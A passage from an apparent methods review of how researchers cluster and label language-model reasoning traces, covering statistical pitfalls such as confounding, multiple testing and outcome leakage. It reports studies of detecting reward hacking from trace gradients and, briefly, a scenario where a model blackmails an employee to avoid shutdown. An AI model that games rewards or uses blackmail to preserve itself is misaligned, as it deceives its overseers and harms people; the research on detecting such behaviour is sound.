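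The method clusters whole traces rather than individual steps, using their gradients instead of their text. For each trace, it computes how a small set of parameters attached to the model would have to change to make that trace more likely. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers, then uses k-means to sort the traces into two clusters. A judge, GPT-5.3, reads the 16 traces closest to the centre of each cluster without being told what the loophole is. The cluster with more apparently honest traces gets the label "non-hacking".

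The judge picked the right cluster at every reported training step, but its estimates of the percentage of honest traces were often far off. In the coding task at step 75, it judged 100% of the traces it read from the non-hacking cluster to be honest, compared with 59% according to the hint swap. In mathematics at step 20, it judged 31% of the traces in the hacking cluster to be honest, when the true figure was under 5%. Wang, Pham and colleagues say that the judge tends to overestimate honesty, but it sometimes underestimated it. At step 10 in mathematics, it put the non-hacking cluster at 75%, compared with 82% according to the hint swap. Sampling may explain part of the gap, since the traces nearest a cluster's centre may be more honest than the rest.

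This kind of labelling is good enough to decide which of two clusters contains more hacks, but not to estimate how often the model hacks or to treat each trace in the "non-hacking" cluster as honest. The same caution applies to a text cluster labelled "sincere concern for the candidate", for which there may be no equivalent of the hint swap. Wang, Pham and colleagues had no hint to swap in their third task, multiple-choice logic questions, and used another language model's verdict on the reasoning as the ground truth.

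### Sentences with two functions

Labellers often disagree because a sentence does more than one thing. Splitting the sentence into smaller steps doesn't always help. For example, the remark "this variable is the most frequent, in both positive and negative form" is about both frequency and balance.

Erata and colleagues let the judge assign every strategy that applied, and it gave 855 labels to 388 traces, or 2.2 per trace. It also had to choose one primary label. Its instructions were to prefer the more specific category, not to default to frequency, and to choose the strategy mentioned first if several candidates remained. This changes the picture considerably:

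| Strategy in the trace | Traces with this label | Traces with this as primary label | Share that stays primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a frequent variable | 285 | 192 | 67% |
| Split the puzzle evenly | 170 | 60 | 35% |
| Make the remaining puzzles simpler | 169 | 37 | 22% |
| Pick a variable that is often both positive and negative | 89 | 59 | 66% |

The even-splitting strategy appears in almost twice as many traces as the last strategy, but the two are equally common as primary labels. The rules can also conflict. In one trace, the model picks variable 219 because it is the most frequent, then adds that it has both signs. This is a frequency trace under the first-mentioned rule, but it could be a trace about signs under the rule about specific categories.

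A precedence rule can also make a category appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 100 steps in the hiring traces mention only overqualification, 100 mention only salary, and 100 mention both. Suppose also that mentioning salary raises the chance of rejection by 20 percentage points and mentioning overqualification does nothing. If steps that mention both are labelled as salary, the salary category shows an average effect of 20 points and the overqualification category shows none. If they are labelled as overqualification, that category shows an average effect of 10 points, because half its steps also mention salary. A researcher who needs one label per step should repeat the analysis with the precedence reversed. Otherwise, they can keep all the labels and analyse the mixed steps separately.

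### Stability

If clusters reflect something real, they should mostly survive a change in the random starting point, the number of clusters or the embedding model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether the categories depend on the random starting point of training. They clustered reasoning models' activations rather than their text, averaging the activations over each sentence and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This small network learns a fixed number of directions and rebuilds each sentence's activations from at most three of them. Each direction serves as a category, so a sentence can belong to more than one. For a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, they trained a 15-category autoencoder five times with different random seeds and paired up the categories between every two runs.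 On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Earlier research had found a rate of about 30% for large autoencoders.

This looks very stable, but the threshold may be too easy to pass. Venhoff and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper that the directions within an autoencoder consistently had cosines near 1 with each other. If that also holds here, a category could exceed 0.7 even when paired with the wrong partner. The matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.886, so the problem may be less extreme here. Measuring the match rate for deliberately wrong pairs would show whether the threshold is too easy to pass.

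The number of clusters can matter more. On mathematics at training step 10, Wang, Pham and colleagues measured how well their gradient clusters detected hacks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged. K-means scored 0.75 with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. Agglomerative clustering with four clusters scored 0.75, and HDBSCAN scored 0.57. The drop of 0.12 from adding two clusters to k-means seems large enough to check for in any study, though the researchers call the differences modest. Detection with two clusters got worse on the logic questions when a third group of traces appeared later in training. It also got worse in mathematics once over 90% of the responses were hacks, because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size.

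To test whether the clusters depend on the embedding model, a researcher can embed the same steps with a different model, cluster them again, and compute the NMI between the two clusterings. It's also worth recomputing the finding itself, such as the gap in rejection rates between traces with and without a remark about overqualification. Both clusterings may show this gap even if they disagree about many borderline sentences. They may also agree about nearly all sentences but differ on the few that produce the gap.

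### Asking people and models whether the labels fit

Venhoff and colleagues also designed a test for whole sets of labels, which they call taxonomies. They ran it on nine reasoning models, with 5 to 50 categories and six layers of each network. A language model, o4-mini, reads up to 200 sentences from a category and writes a title and a description. A second one, GPT-4.1-mini, then grades the taxonomy in three ways:

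- Consistency: given only the title and description, it decides which sentences from inside and outside the category belong to it. The score is the F1, averaged over categories.
- Completeness: it rates from 0 to 10 how well each sentence fits its assigned category.
- Independence: it rates how similar each pair of categories is, and the score is the share of pairs below the midpoint of the scale.

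The combined score is the average of the three. It rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20. The scores were rescaled within each model so that the worst setting gets 0 and the best gets 1. They can therefore help in choosing a setting, but they don't show whether the resulting taxonomy is good, because even a model with only bad taxonomies would have one near the top of the scale. "Completeness" is a slightly misleading name, because a sentence can fit its category well while the taxonomy lacks some other kind of reasoning.

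Humans then checked the graders, and agreement was moderate (0.45 to 0.52, depending on the measure) but much higher for clearly defined categories. In a more demanding test, a person read sentences from each of one model's 15 categories and wrote titles without seeing o4-mini's. Eight titles matched, six partly matched, and one didn't. The person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, whereas o4-mini had named the function, such as applying known formulas. Both kinds of title can be accurate, but they lead to different explanations of what the model is doing.

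*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) used a weaker human test. Its method clusters descriptions of strategies instead of steps. GPT-4o read traces from three reasoning models and proposed 4,057 contrasts, such as top-down versus bottom-up reasoning. Agglomerative clustering reduced these to six, a number chosen by silhouette score. GPT-4o then assigned each trace to one side of each contrast. Four annotators each looked at 25 responses and answered yes/no questions about whether the results were reasonable. They said yes in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four predefined behaviours, such as backtracking and verification.

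With 100 responses, that difference is far too large to be chance. But only one person saw each response, so we don't know how often annotators would have agreed. They could also have accepted a description that seemed reasonable but was wrong. An annotator who accepted "this response reasons bottom-up" might also have accepted "top-down". Having people choose the side themselves, without seeing GPT-4o's answer, would have tested this.

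The training experiment in *The CoT Encyclopedia* is better evidence, because it checks whether the labels respond to a known change. The researchers trained models on the same mathematics problems in two formats, free-form and multiple-choice. They also compared training on mathematics with training on general knowledge, both in multiple-choice format. They measured the differences in strategy with Cohen's d, which is the difference between groups relative to the spread within them. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The effects were below 0.2 for changing the subject and up to 1.5 for changing the format. Models trained on multiple-choice questions tended to compare several approaches early on, while those trained on free-form questions tended to follow one approach and keep checking it.

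Arbitrary labels wouldn't produce such a pattern, but the labels might still reflect something simpler than strategy. The models trained on free-form problems wrote longer answers and used the word "wait" 4.6 times as often, and a judge could be responding to those differences.

### Whether the labels match the model's internal states

A label describes text, and the network might not distinguish the functions that a reader sees in it. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does on mathematical problems in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. GPT-5 divided correct traces into short spans and labelled each span with one of eight functions, including recalling a formula, breaking the problem into parts and doing arithmetic. Its labels matched the human majority on 76.2% of the 84 spans that people also labelled.

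The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a span's function from the model's hidden states. Unlike clustering, the probe learns from the labels. They measured its success on new spans with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random span with a given function scores higher for that function than a random span without it, with 0.5 being chance. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.937. A classifier given only the words reached 0.849, and one given only the position in the trace reached 0.718.

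These comparisons matter because a span's words and position can both reveal a lot about its function. For example, the clusters of Yu and colleagues may partly reflect position. Here, the probe still scored between 0.916 and 0.973 when the researchers compared only spans from similar positions, and 0.919 on spans containing words typical of a different function. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about function beyond vocabulary and position.

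A probe is trained to find whatever separates the labels, even if other differences between the spans are much larger, so a clustering algorithm might not find the same eight groups on its own. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detects to reach its answer.

Venhoff and colleagues tested their categories by intervening on a base model, the version before reasoning training, as it wrote text. Wherever its next token would differ from the reasoning model's, they used the autoencoder to choose a category and added a vector for that category to the base model's activations. In two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model. Choosing the category at random closed only 20–28%, so the distinctions between the categories carry information about what the model should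 do next.

This experiment doesn't use the category names, so wrong labels would not have changed the result. The result also depends on how the reasoning model learned to reason. For models trained to imitate another model's traces, the method closed only about 11% of the gap. The base models may lack these kinds of reasoning, or the researchers may not have found the right vectors for them.

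## Associations between clusters and outcomes

The easiest way to look for an explanation is to count which clusters go with which outcomes, and researchers can do this for thousands of finished traces. Of the 1,000 hiring traces in the earlier example, 600 ended in a rejection. The rejection rate was 83% among traces that mentioned overqualification and 47% among the rest. But ordinary features of traces can produce a gap this large even if mentioning overqualification has no effect on the decision.

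### Success rates for kinds of sentence

*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* tries to measure how reliable a model is at each kind of reasoning. An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, solved 1,000 grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM8K, once each, and got 849 right. The researcher clustered the embeddings of all their sentences with HDBSCAN and had a second model, gpt-4o-mini, name the clusters. A cluster's correctness rate is the share of its sentences that come from solutions with a correct final answer. The paper highlights these clusters:

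| Cluster | Sentences | Correctness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating total cost of items | 26 | 100% |
| Sequential calculation steps | 22 | 100% |
| Calculating total costs or profits | 61 | 95.1% |
| Calculating current ages and differences | 13 | 46.2% |
| Calculating net effects and time | 13 | 46.2% |
| Substituting and simplifying equations | 11 | 27.3% |
| Calculating and rounding time or quantity | 11 | 27.3% |
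| Calculating combinations with restrictions | 11 | 0% |

The researcher concludes that the model has mastered some skills and fails completely at closely related ones, in a way that humans don't. The counting rule can't support that conclusion. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence in the solution counts as failed, so a solution with seven correct steps and a mistake in the eighth adds eight failures. The researcher defends the rule by saying that one error invalidates the whole solution. That's true, but under this rule a cluster's success rate measures how often the model solves the problems in which such sentences occur, not how often the sentences are correct. The rate for simplifying equations could be 27% even if the model never made a mistake in algebra, if the problems with equations were hard for some other reason.

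Sentences from the same solution also succeed or fail together. The last cluster is about combinations of toppings, a subject so narrow that all 11 sentences may come from one or two problems. If the sentences were independent, the chance of 11 failures would be about one in a billion (0.151¹¹). If they all come from one problem, the chance is 15%, the model's overall failure rate. The paper's significance tests treat each sentence as a separate observation, and the paper doesn't report how many problems each cluster's sentences come from.

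### Behavioral Lift

Counting whole traces avoids the problem of sentences that fail together. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, did this for 15,282 traces from 15 models on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of text only, and three include images. The researchers didn't cluster the traces. Instead, GPT-4o marked each of nine predefined behaviours as present or absent. The Behavioral Lift of a behaviour b is

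Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

One can compute the same difference for a cluster and any outcome. In the hiring example, the Lift of "notes overqualification" for rejection is 83 − 47 = 36 percentage points. These are some of the main values that Nyandwi and colleagues report:

| Behaviour | Accuracy with it (text) | Accuracy without it (text) | Lift (text) | Lift (images) |
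|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment: uses the right facts or framework | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 | +53.7 |
| Confidence calibration: is as certain as its reasoning justifies | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | +72.2 |
| Self-awareness: notes missing information | 95.2% | 42.5% | +52.7 | +62.0 |
| Planning | 67.1% | 40.8% | +26.3 | +6.6 |
| Self-correction | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Hypothesis testing | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
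| Uncertainty acknowledgment: expresses doubt | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | −16.1 |

Reasoning models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt far more often than comparison models without reasoning training, yet these behaviours have some of the lowest Lifts. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training doesn't preferentially increase the behaviours most associated with correct answers. The main study used small models, with three to nine billion parameters, but the ranking of behaviours was similar for seven frontier models on difficult science questions.

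The highest values are hard to interpret because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the traces. Among text traces with a wrong answer, it labelled only 0.6% as showing well-calibrated confidence, although 30.8% expressed doubt. Expressing doubt about weak reasoning counts as well calibrated under the study's definition, so the true share is probably higher. GPT-4o may have labelled traces as overconfident because their answers were wrong, in which case the Lift of 80 points arises partly because the label already reflects correctness.

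The calibration label reflects more than whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o found good calibration in 3.4% of the text traces that it judged to be lucky guesses (correct answers with bad reasoning), against 95.9% of those it judged to be sound. But it made all these judgements in the same pass, so they aren't independent. The researchers also flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, which reduced the Lift of confidence calibration on text from 79.6 to 47.7 points and left the ranking almost unchanged. This test shows the effect of random errors, which make a Lift smaller. It can't detect errors that depend on the answer, which can create a Lift. Having GPT-4o label the traces again without the answer would detect those errors.

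The same problem affects any label that assesses quality. In the traces about images, mentioning what is in the image has a Lift of −3.3 points, and describing it accurately has a Lift of +60.9. Models unsurprisingly do better when they read the image correctly. A label such as "notes overqualification" is safer for explaining a decision than "assesses the candidate carefully", because a judge can apply the first without an opinion on whether the decision was right.

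### Problem difficulty as a shared cause

Suppose a model writes "Let me check" in 20 of 100 traces on easy problems and in 80 of 100 traces on hard ones. Its accuracy is 90% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, whether or not it writes the phrase.

| Problems | Traces with "Let me check" | Correct | Traces without it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
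| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

The Lift of "Let me check" is 42 − 78 = −36 points, although the step has no effect on the outcome. The Lift is negative because most traces with the step are on hard problems, while most traces without it are on easy ones.

Difficulty can also hide a real benefit. Suppose checking raises accuracy by 10 points on both kinds of problem, to 100% and 40%. The traces with the step then contain 20 + 32 = 52 correct answers, and the Lift is still negative, at −26 points. A developer who trained the model to stop checking would lower its accuracy.

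Pooling different kinds of model has a similar effect in Nyandwi and colleagues' data. On the image benchmarks, expressing doubt has a Lift of −30.2 points among reasoning models and −24.8 among the comparison models, but −16.1 when the two groups are pooled. Reasoning models express doubt much more often and are also more accurate, so pooling makes doubt look less harmful than it does in either group.

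The main Lift values don't adjust for difficulty, because they pool all the questions. Nyandwi and colleagues adjust for it in a separate analysis, by comparing traces of the same question. They had two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, write eight traces for each of 250 competition mathematics problems. One version is a reasoning model, and the other is an "instruct" model, trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. For each question q, they computed

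Δ(q) = accuracy of traces with b − accuracy of traces without b

and averaged it over the questions that had both kinds of trace:

| Behaviour | Reasoning version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Confidence calibration | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing doubt | +0.6 | −9.4 |

For the reasoning version, the disadvantage of expressing doubt disappears. This would be expected if models mostly express doubt on hard questions. However, the two results aren't strictly comparable, because the main Lift values cover many more models and subjects. The advantage of confidence calibration remains, so question difficulty can't fully explain it.

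The average leaves out questions on which the behaviour appears in all eight traces or in none. For knowledge alignment in the reasoning version, only 110 of the 250 questions remain. The researchers also repeated the pooled analysis within groups of traces that GPT-4o rated as similarly complex. This is a weaker adjustment, because the rating describes the response rather than the question. The definition of the highest rating mentions hypothesis testing and self-correction, so grouping traces by complexity partly groups them by the behaviours under study.

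Comparing traces of the same question doesn't remove differences that arise during the reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that a trace already on a good path may both express well-calibrated confidence and reach the right answer. Similarly, a mistake can lead to both doubt and a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a skater faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to the right, or six and a quarter turns. The model first writes that she ends up facing west, then writes that it may be confused, and alternates between west and the correct answer, east. Because the doubt came after the mistake, doubt would be associated with wrong answers in cases like this even if it made the model more likely to recover.

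Self-correction has a modest Lift overall, partly because many of the traces without it had nothing to correct. It can therefore help to compare only traces that contain a mistake. Among the 4,778 traces in which GPT-4o found at least one failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more accurate than those without it. This difference may be a better estimate of the effect of self-correction, but it depends on GPT-4o spotting failures equally well in traces with right and wrong answers.

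### Steps that report a decision

A step can strongly predict an outcome while having little effect on it. In a study of how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues note that when the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appears, the answer is no 99% of the time, but the sentence's causal effect is minuscule. The earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. Ranking clusters by association would still put this sentence at or near the top.

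Researchers can remove clusters of steps that openly state the answer, but other steps reflect a decision less obviously. Nyandwi and colleagues present a trace that solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ as an example of good calibration. The model derives x = 4, confirms it by substitution and again with logarithms, and then writes that the solution seems solid. Its stated confidence reflects checks that had already confirmed the right answer.

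A step can come before the answer without influencing it. In a sample of reasoning-model traces, Nyandwi and colleagues found that four behaviours, including confidence calibration, first appeared about a third of the way through on average, while the model committed to an answer 79–94% of the way through. But the outcome may become almost certain long before the model writes its answer.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares what 25 models write while they play 38 economic games. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The analysis covers the models' visible responses but not the separate thinking text that some of them produce. Its embedding uses word counts to score each text on 5,000 words, gives rarer words more weight, and compresses the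 scores to 384 numbers. Such an embedding can't recognise a paraphrase that uses different words. It also drops very common words, which usually include "not", so "I will defect" and "I will not defect" can look alike.

Overall, the texts hardly separate by the company that made the model (silhouette score 0.001), though Anthropic's models do resemble each other. Wording is more clearly associated with behavior at the end of the games. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine but never in round ten, the last, and the wording of the Gemini 3 models changed from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

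Affonso takes the change in wording as evidence that the models build trust and then exploit it. That may be right, but a model that writes "defect" just before it defects may only be stating its choice. The prompt also gives the round number and the total number of rounds, which could affect both the wording and the choice. Comparing responses within round ten would hold the round constant, but if the model defects every time, there is no variation in its choices to explain.

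### Length and position

A long trace is more likely to contain any given step. Suppose each sentence has a 2% chance of being "Let me check", regardless of what the model is doing. The phrase then appears in 33% of traces with 20 sentences and in 87% of traces with 100. If the short traces are 90% accurate, the long ones are 50% accurate, and there are equally many of each, accuracy is 61% among traces with the phrase and 83% among those without it. The phrase appears to lower accuracy by 22 points, even though the model inserts it at random.

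Solution length also affects the results of *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The paper compares every cluster with a baseline of 84.9%, the share of problems the model solved, but the right baseline is the share of sentences that come from correct solutions. If correct solutions averaged six sentences and wrong ones eight, that share would be 81%, and an average cluster would look slightly brittle.

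The usual remedy is to compare traces of similar length. When Nyandwi and colleagues sorted their traces into five groups by word count, confidence calibration and knowledge alignment still had the highest Lifts. But a step can make a trace longer. If "Let me check" helps because it leads to twenty more sentences of useful work, comparing only traces of similar length leaves part of that benefit out of the comparison. Comparing traces for the same question avoids this problem but doesn't control for differences in their length.

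The outcome usually becomes more certain as a trace goes on. In a hiring trace, a remark about salary in the third sentence comes while the decision is still open, but the same remark near the end may follow twenty sentences that have nearly settled it. Clusters that tend to occur late will therefore often have stronger associations with the outcome than early ones, even if the early steps have larger effects, so ranking them all together by Lift tends to put the late ones higher.

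### Selecting traces by outcome

In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gpt-4o-mini found the first error in each of the 151 wrong solutions, and classed 75 of them as errors of reasoning and 50 as errors of calculation. These counts are a reasonable description of how the model fails, but they can't show which features of a solution make failure more likely, because that requires knowing how common the same features are in the 849 correct solutions.

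Macar and colleagues also select by outcome when they study a scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. For each model, they start with 20 traces that all end in blackmail, then resample from points within them, which also produces traces with other outcomes. Without resampling, finding a plan in 19 of the 20 traces would be little evidence that planning is associated with blackmail, since the model might plan just as often when it doesn't blackmail anyone.

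Selecting traces by outcome can also create associations between steps. Suppose the hiring model mentions a missing licence in half of its traces and overqualification in half, independently of each other, and rejects the candidate if it mentions either. Out of 100 traces, 25 mention both, 25 only the licence, 25 only overqualification and 25 neither, so 75 end in rejection. Among these 75, overqualification comes up in half of the traces that mention the licence and in all of those that don't. Someone who read only the rejections might wrongly conclude that mentioning the licence makes the model less likely to mention overqualification.

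### Testing many clusters at once

The cluster numbers in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* go up to 172. Testing about 170 clusters at the 5% significance level would produce up to eight or nine significant results on average, even if no cluster differed from the baseline. The paper reports that all eight clusters in its table are significant at this level and doesn't mention a correction for the number of tests.

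The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 170 ≈ 0.0003. In a rough calculation that treats sentences as independent and uses the 84.9% baseline, only the two clusters at 27.3% and the one at 0% remain significant. The clusters with perfect scores don't, because a run of 26 correct sentences has a probability of 0.849²⁶, or 1.4%, which is unremarkable among 170 clusters. The three that remain have only 11 sentences each, so a single problem could affect their scores the most.

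A small cluster can easily count as significantly unreliable, but not as significantly reliable. In a cluster of 11 sentences, having six or fewer from correct solutions is enough to make it significantly unreliable. But even if all 11 come from correct solutions, the probability of this happening by chance is 17%, which is too high for the cluster to count as significantly reliable. Under the same assumptions, a cluster needs at least 19 sentences to qualify as reliable, which helps explain why the paper's reliable clusters have 22 to 61 sentences and its brittle ones 11 to 13.

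A good safeguard is to look for interesting clusters in one half of the problems and test only those clusters in the other half. The split should be by problem rather than by sentence, so that sentences from the same solution don't end up in both halves. For a single prompt, as in the hiring example, one would split the traces instead.

### Finding candidates and ruling out explanations

Associations help researchers decide which clusters to test. Resampling 100 continuations after each of the 30,000 steps in 1,000 hiring traces would require 3 million continuations, whereas counting clusters requires none. A researcher can rank the clusters by Lift on a single prompt, remove those that state the decision, and resample for the highest-ranked of the rest. Including a few clusters with low Lift also helps, because a helpful step can look harmful if the model mostly uses it when it is already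 likely to fail.

As a simple follow-up, Nyandwi and colleagues instructed the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to show the three behaviours with the highest Lift, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. When they instructed it to express doubt at every step, accuracy fell to 80.2%. These results suggest that the Lift ranking has some use, but the instructions changed several things at once. The first instruction raised the share of traces with good calibration only from 58.6% to 62.0%, and the share with self-awareness fell, so the accuracy gain may have come from something else in the prompt.

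Counts can also rule out some explanations without an experiment. If the hiring model rejects even one candidate without mentioning overqualification, then it doesn't reject candidates only after mentioning it. A remark also can't explain rejections in which it doesn't appear. In the 1,000 hiring traces, the remark about overqualification appears in 300 of the 600 rejections, so at least half of the rejections must have another explanation.

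## Predicting the outcome from the clusters seen so far

An association between a cluster and an outcome may be due to chance in the traces where a researcher found it. A stricter test is to have a program predict the outcome from the clusters that have appeared so far in a trace, then check its predictions against held-out rollouts.

### Matching a prefix to earlier traces

This test of semantic step clustering used one prompt, a competition mathematics problem, to tune the forecasting procedure and six others to evaluate it. For each prompt, about 100 prefixes were taken from the 1,000 traces behind the graph by cutting each chosen trace at a random point. The model then continued each prefix 150 times. The share of correct answers served as the true value to predict, V(i) with a correct answer as the outcome. With 150 continuations, this share has a standard error of at most about 4 percentage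 points.

To forecast the outcome, a program turns the prefix into a sequence of L clusters and slides a window of L clusters along each of the 1,000 traces. At each position, it finds the longest common subsequence of the prefix and the window, which is the longest list of clusters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the prefix 12, 4, 31, 7 and the window 12, 31, 9, 7, this is 12, 31, 7.

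Some matches are worth more than others, since nearly every trace restates the question at some point. If a share p of the traces that pass through cluster v end in a correct answer, the entropy of its outcomes and its weight are

H(v) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

w(v) = 1 − H(v)

A cluster with 90% correct and 10% wrong answers has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits and a weight of 0.53. A 50/50 cluster has an entropy of 1 bit and a weight of 0. If the splits are 90/10 for cluster 12, 50/50 for cluster 31 and 80/20 for cluster 7 (weight 0.28), the window above scores 0.53 + 0 + 0.28 = 0.81. Each trace gets the score of its best window. The forecast is the share of correct answers among the 20 highest-scoring traces, weighted by score.

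The weight measures how one-sided a cluster's outcomes are, which can differ from how much the cluster helps predict the outcome. If the model solves a puzzle 90% of the time, a cluster that appears in every trace has a weight of 0.53, although it doesn't help predict the outcome. A cluster whose traces are split 50/50 between success and failure has a weight of 0, although it should lower the forecast from 90% to 50%. Comparing each cluster's outcomes with the overall success rate would fix this. A cluster that appears in only one trace also gets the maximum weight of 1.

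### Results against the baselines

The developers measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares. They compared the graph with several other methods and with a constant guess of 50%:

| Method | Average error compared with always guessing 50% |
|---|---|
| Cluster graph | lower (the lowest of all) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, given the prefix and 20 traces | lower, similar to the graph |
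| Gemini 3 Pro, given only the puzzle and the prefix | higher |
| Same window matching, with embeddings of sentences instead of clusters | higher |
| Same window matching, with embeddings of smaller steps instead of clusters | higher |
| Similarity between the whole prefix and whole traces | higher |

Clustering clearly helps this procedure, since the versions without clusters did worse than always guessing 50%. But 50% is a weak baseline. The best constant guess is roughly the model's overall success rate on the puzzle. For example, if half the prefixes have a true value of 100% and half have 60%, always guessing 50% gives an RMSE of 0.36, while guessing the average, 80%, gives 0.20. So beating 50% doesn't by itself show that a method captures anything about individual prefixes. The graph's lead over the methods without clusters is better evidence, because those methods also average the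 outcomes of 20 traces and could have captured the overall success rate in the same way.

The results also depend on how many of a prefix's continuations agree on whether the answer is right. When at least 90% agreed, the graph did about as well as Gemini with 20 traces, and the methods without clusters did very badly. When 70–90% agreed, all methods performed similarly. When 50–70% agreed, the graph did better than Gemini but worse than the methods without clusters. Those methods predicted between 30% and 50% for the vast majority of prefixes, which is bound to be nearly right when the true value is close to 50%.

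The graph's advantage therefore comes mainly from prefixes whose outcome is nearly certain. Some of these prefixes probably end late in a trace, after the model has written down its answer but before it has submitted it. The graph has clusters for statements of an answer, which make the outcome easy to predict. Repeating the test only on prefixes that end before the first mention of an answer would show how much the earlier reasoning contributes.

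The developers also changed one part of the procedure at a time. Comparing the prefix only with the beginning of each trace made the forecasts clearly worse, as did giving all clusters the same weight or counting the top 20 traces equally. The first result suggests that the same ideas come up at different points in different traces. Requiring the matched clusters to be adjacent made little difference, and neither did using all 1,000 traces instead of the top 20. But every version still required the clusters to appear in the same order.

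### Clusters of an agent's actions

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tested whether order matters. The researchers studied agents, which are models that use tools to work on a task over many turns, on three benchmarks: customer service, calling software functions, and diagnosing a simulated patient. Three models each attempted every task 50 times, and the researchers kept only the tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

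A step here is an action and the observation that follows it, such as a database query and its result. The researchers embedded the steps and used HDBSCAN to cluster them separately for each task. They then trained a simple classifier on about 33 runs of a task and used it to score the remaining runs of the same task.

They report the AUROC, here the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, with ties counting half. The measure ignores the size of the scores, so a classifier that gives every success 51% and every failure 49% has a perfect AUROC of 1. These are the averages over the three models:

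| Benchmark | Clusters without order | Plus pairs of successive clusters | Plus sequences of up to five | Embeddings without clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Function calling | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The highest AUROC for clusters was 0.95, for GPT-5-mini on function calling. This was also the only case where order clearly helped, as the AUROC without it was 0.91. Knowing which clusters a run passes through was generally enough. But 33 runs are very few for learning which sequences of five clusters lead to failure, so order may matter more than it appears to here.

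These classifiers also use the complete run. Success in the customer service tasks depends largely on the final state of a database, and a complete run includes the actions that changed it. A cluster such as "issues the refund" can therefore be almost the same as the outcome. Gill and colleagues also tested forecasts during a run, with a larger model that uses the embeddings without clustering them. When at least 90% confidence was required, this model predicted the outcome early in 45% of customer service runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. For function calling, it made early predictions in 37% of runs, with 90% accuracy. For medical diagnosis, its early predictions were close to chance.

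### Why they left out the reasoning text

Gill and colleagues excluded the agents' reasoning because it added no useful information to the actions and observations. They tested this on a single model and benchmark, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking on customer service, since the other two models don't expose their reasoning. The table shows the best AUROC for each kind of text:

| Text used | Without clusters | With clusters |
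|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Reasoning only | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

The reasoning alone predicts the outcome quite well, but clustering loses much of that information, possibly because each turn's reasoning gets a single embedding, which may mix several ideas. Splitting the reasoning into sentences first, as in semantic step clustering, might work better.

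The result also doesn't show whether the reasoning influences the outcome. If an agent decides in its reasoning to issue a refund and then issues it, anyone who sees the refund learns nothing more about the outcome from the reasoning, even though the reasoning led to the refund. The result would be the same if the agent had settled on the refund beforehand and the reasoning only described it.

### Outcome leakage

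In the medical benchmark, a run ends when the agent states its diagnosis, which the benchmark compares with the correct one. A classifier given this last step could learn from the training runs which diagnosis passes, then check new runs for it. It would score very well without using anything from the interview or the tests. Gill and colleagues therefore removed the final step of every run before clustering.

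This is outcome leakage, in which a predictor has access to information that contains the outcome or that nobody would have at the time of the forecast. Removing the last step of a reasoning trace may not prevent this, because a provisional answer often appears halfway through and is repeated several times.

A trace's length can also leak its outcome. If a program makes its forecast 20% of the way through a trace and has seen ten steps, the whole trace must have 50 steps. If failed traces tend to be longer, that total helps predict the outcome, but nobody could know it while the model is still writing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making forecasts after a fixed number of turns.

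Outcomes can also leak when prefixes of the same trace appear in both the training and test data, because a classifier can match a test prefix to its trace and predict the outcome it saw in training. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts the results of agent runs before they finish, keeps all prefixes of a run on the same side of the split.

### Forecasts that only recognise hard tasks

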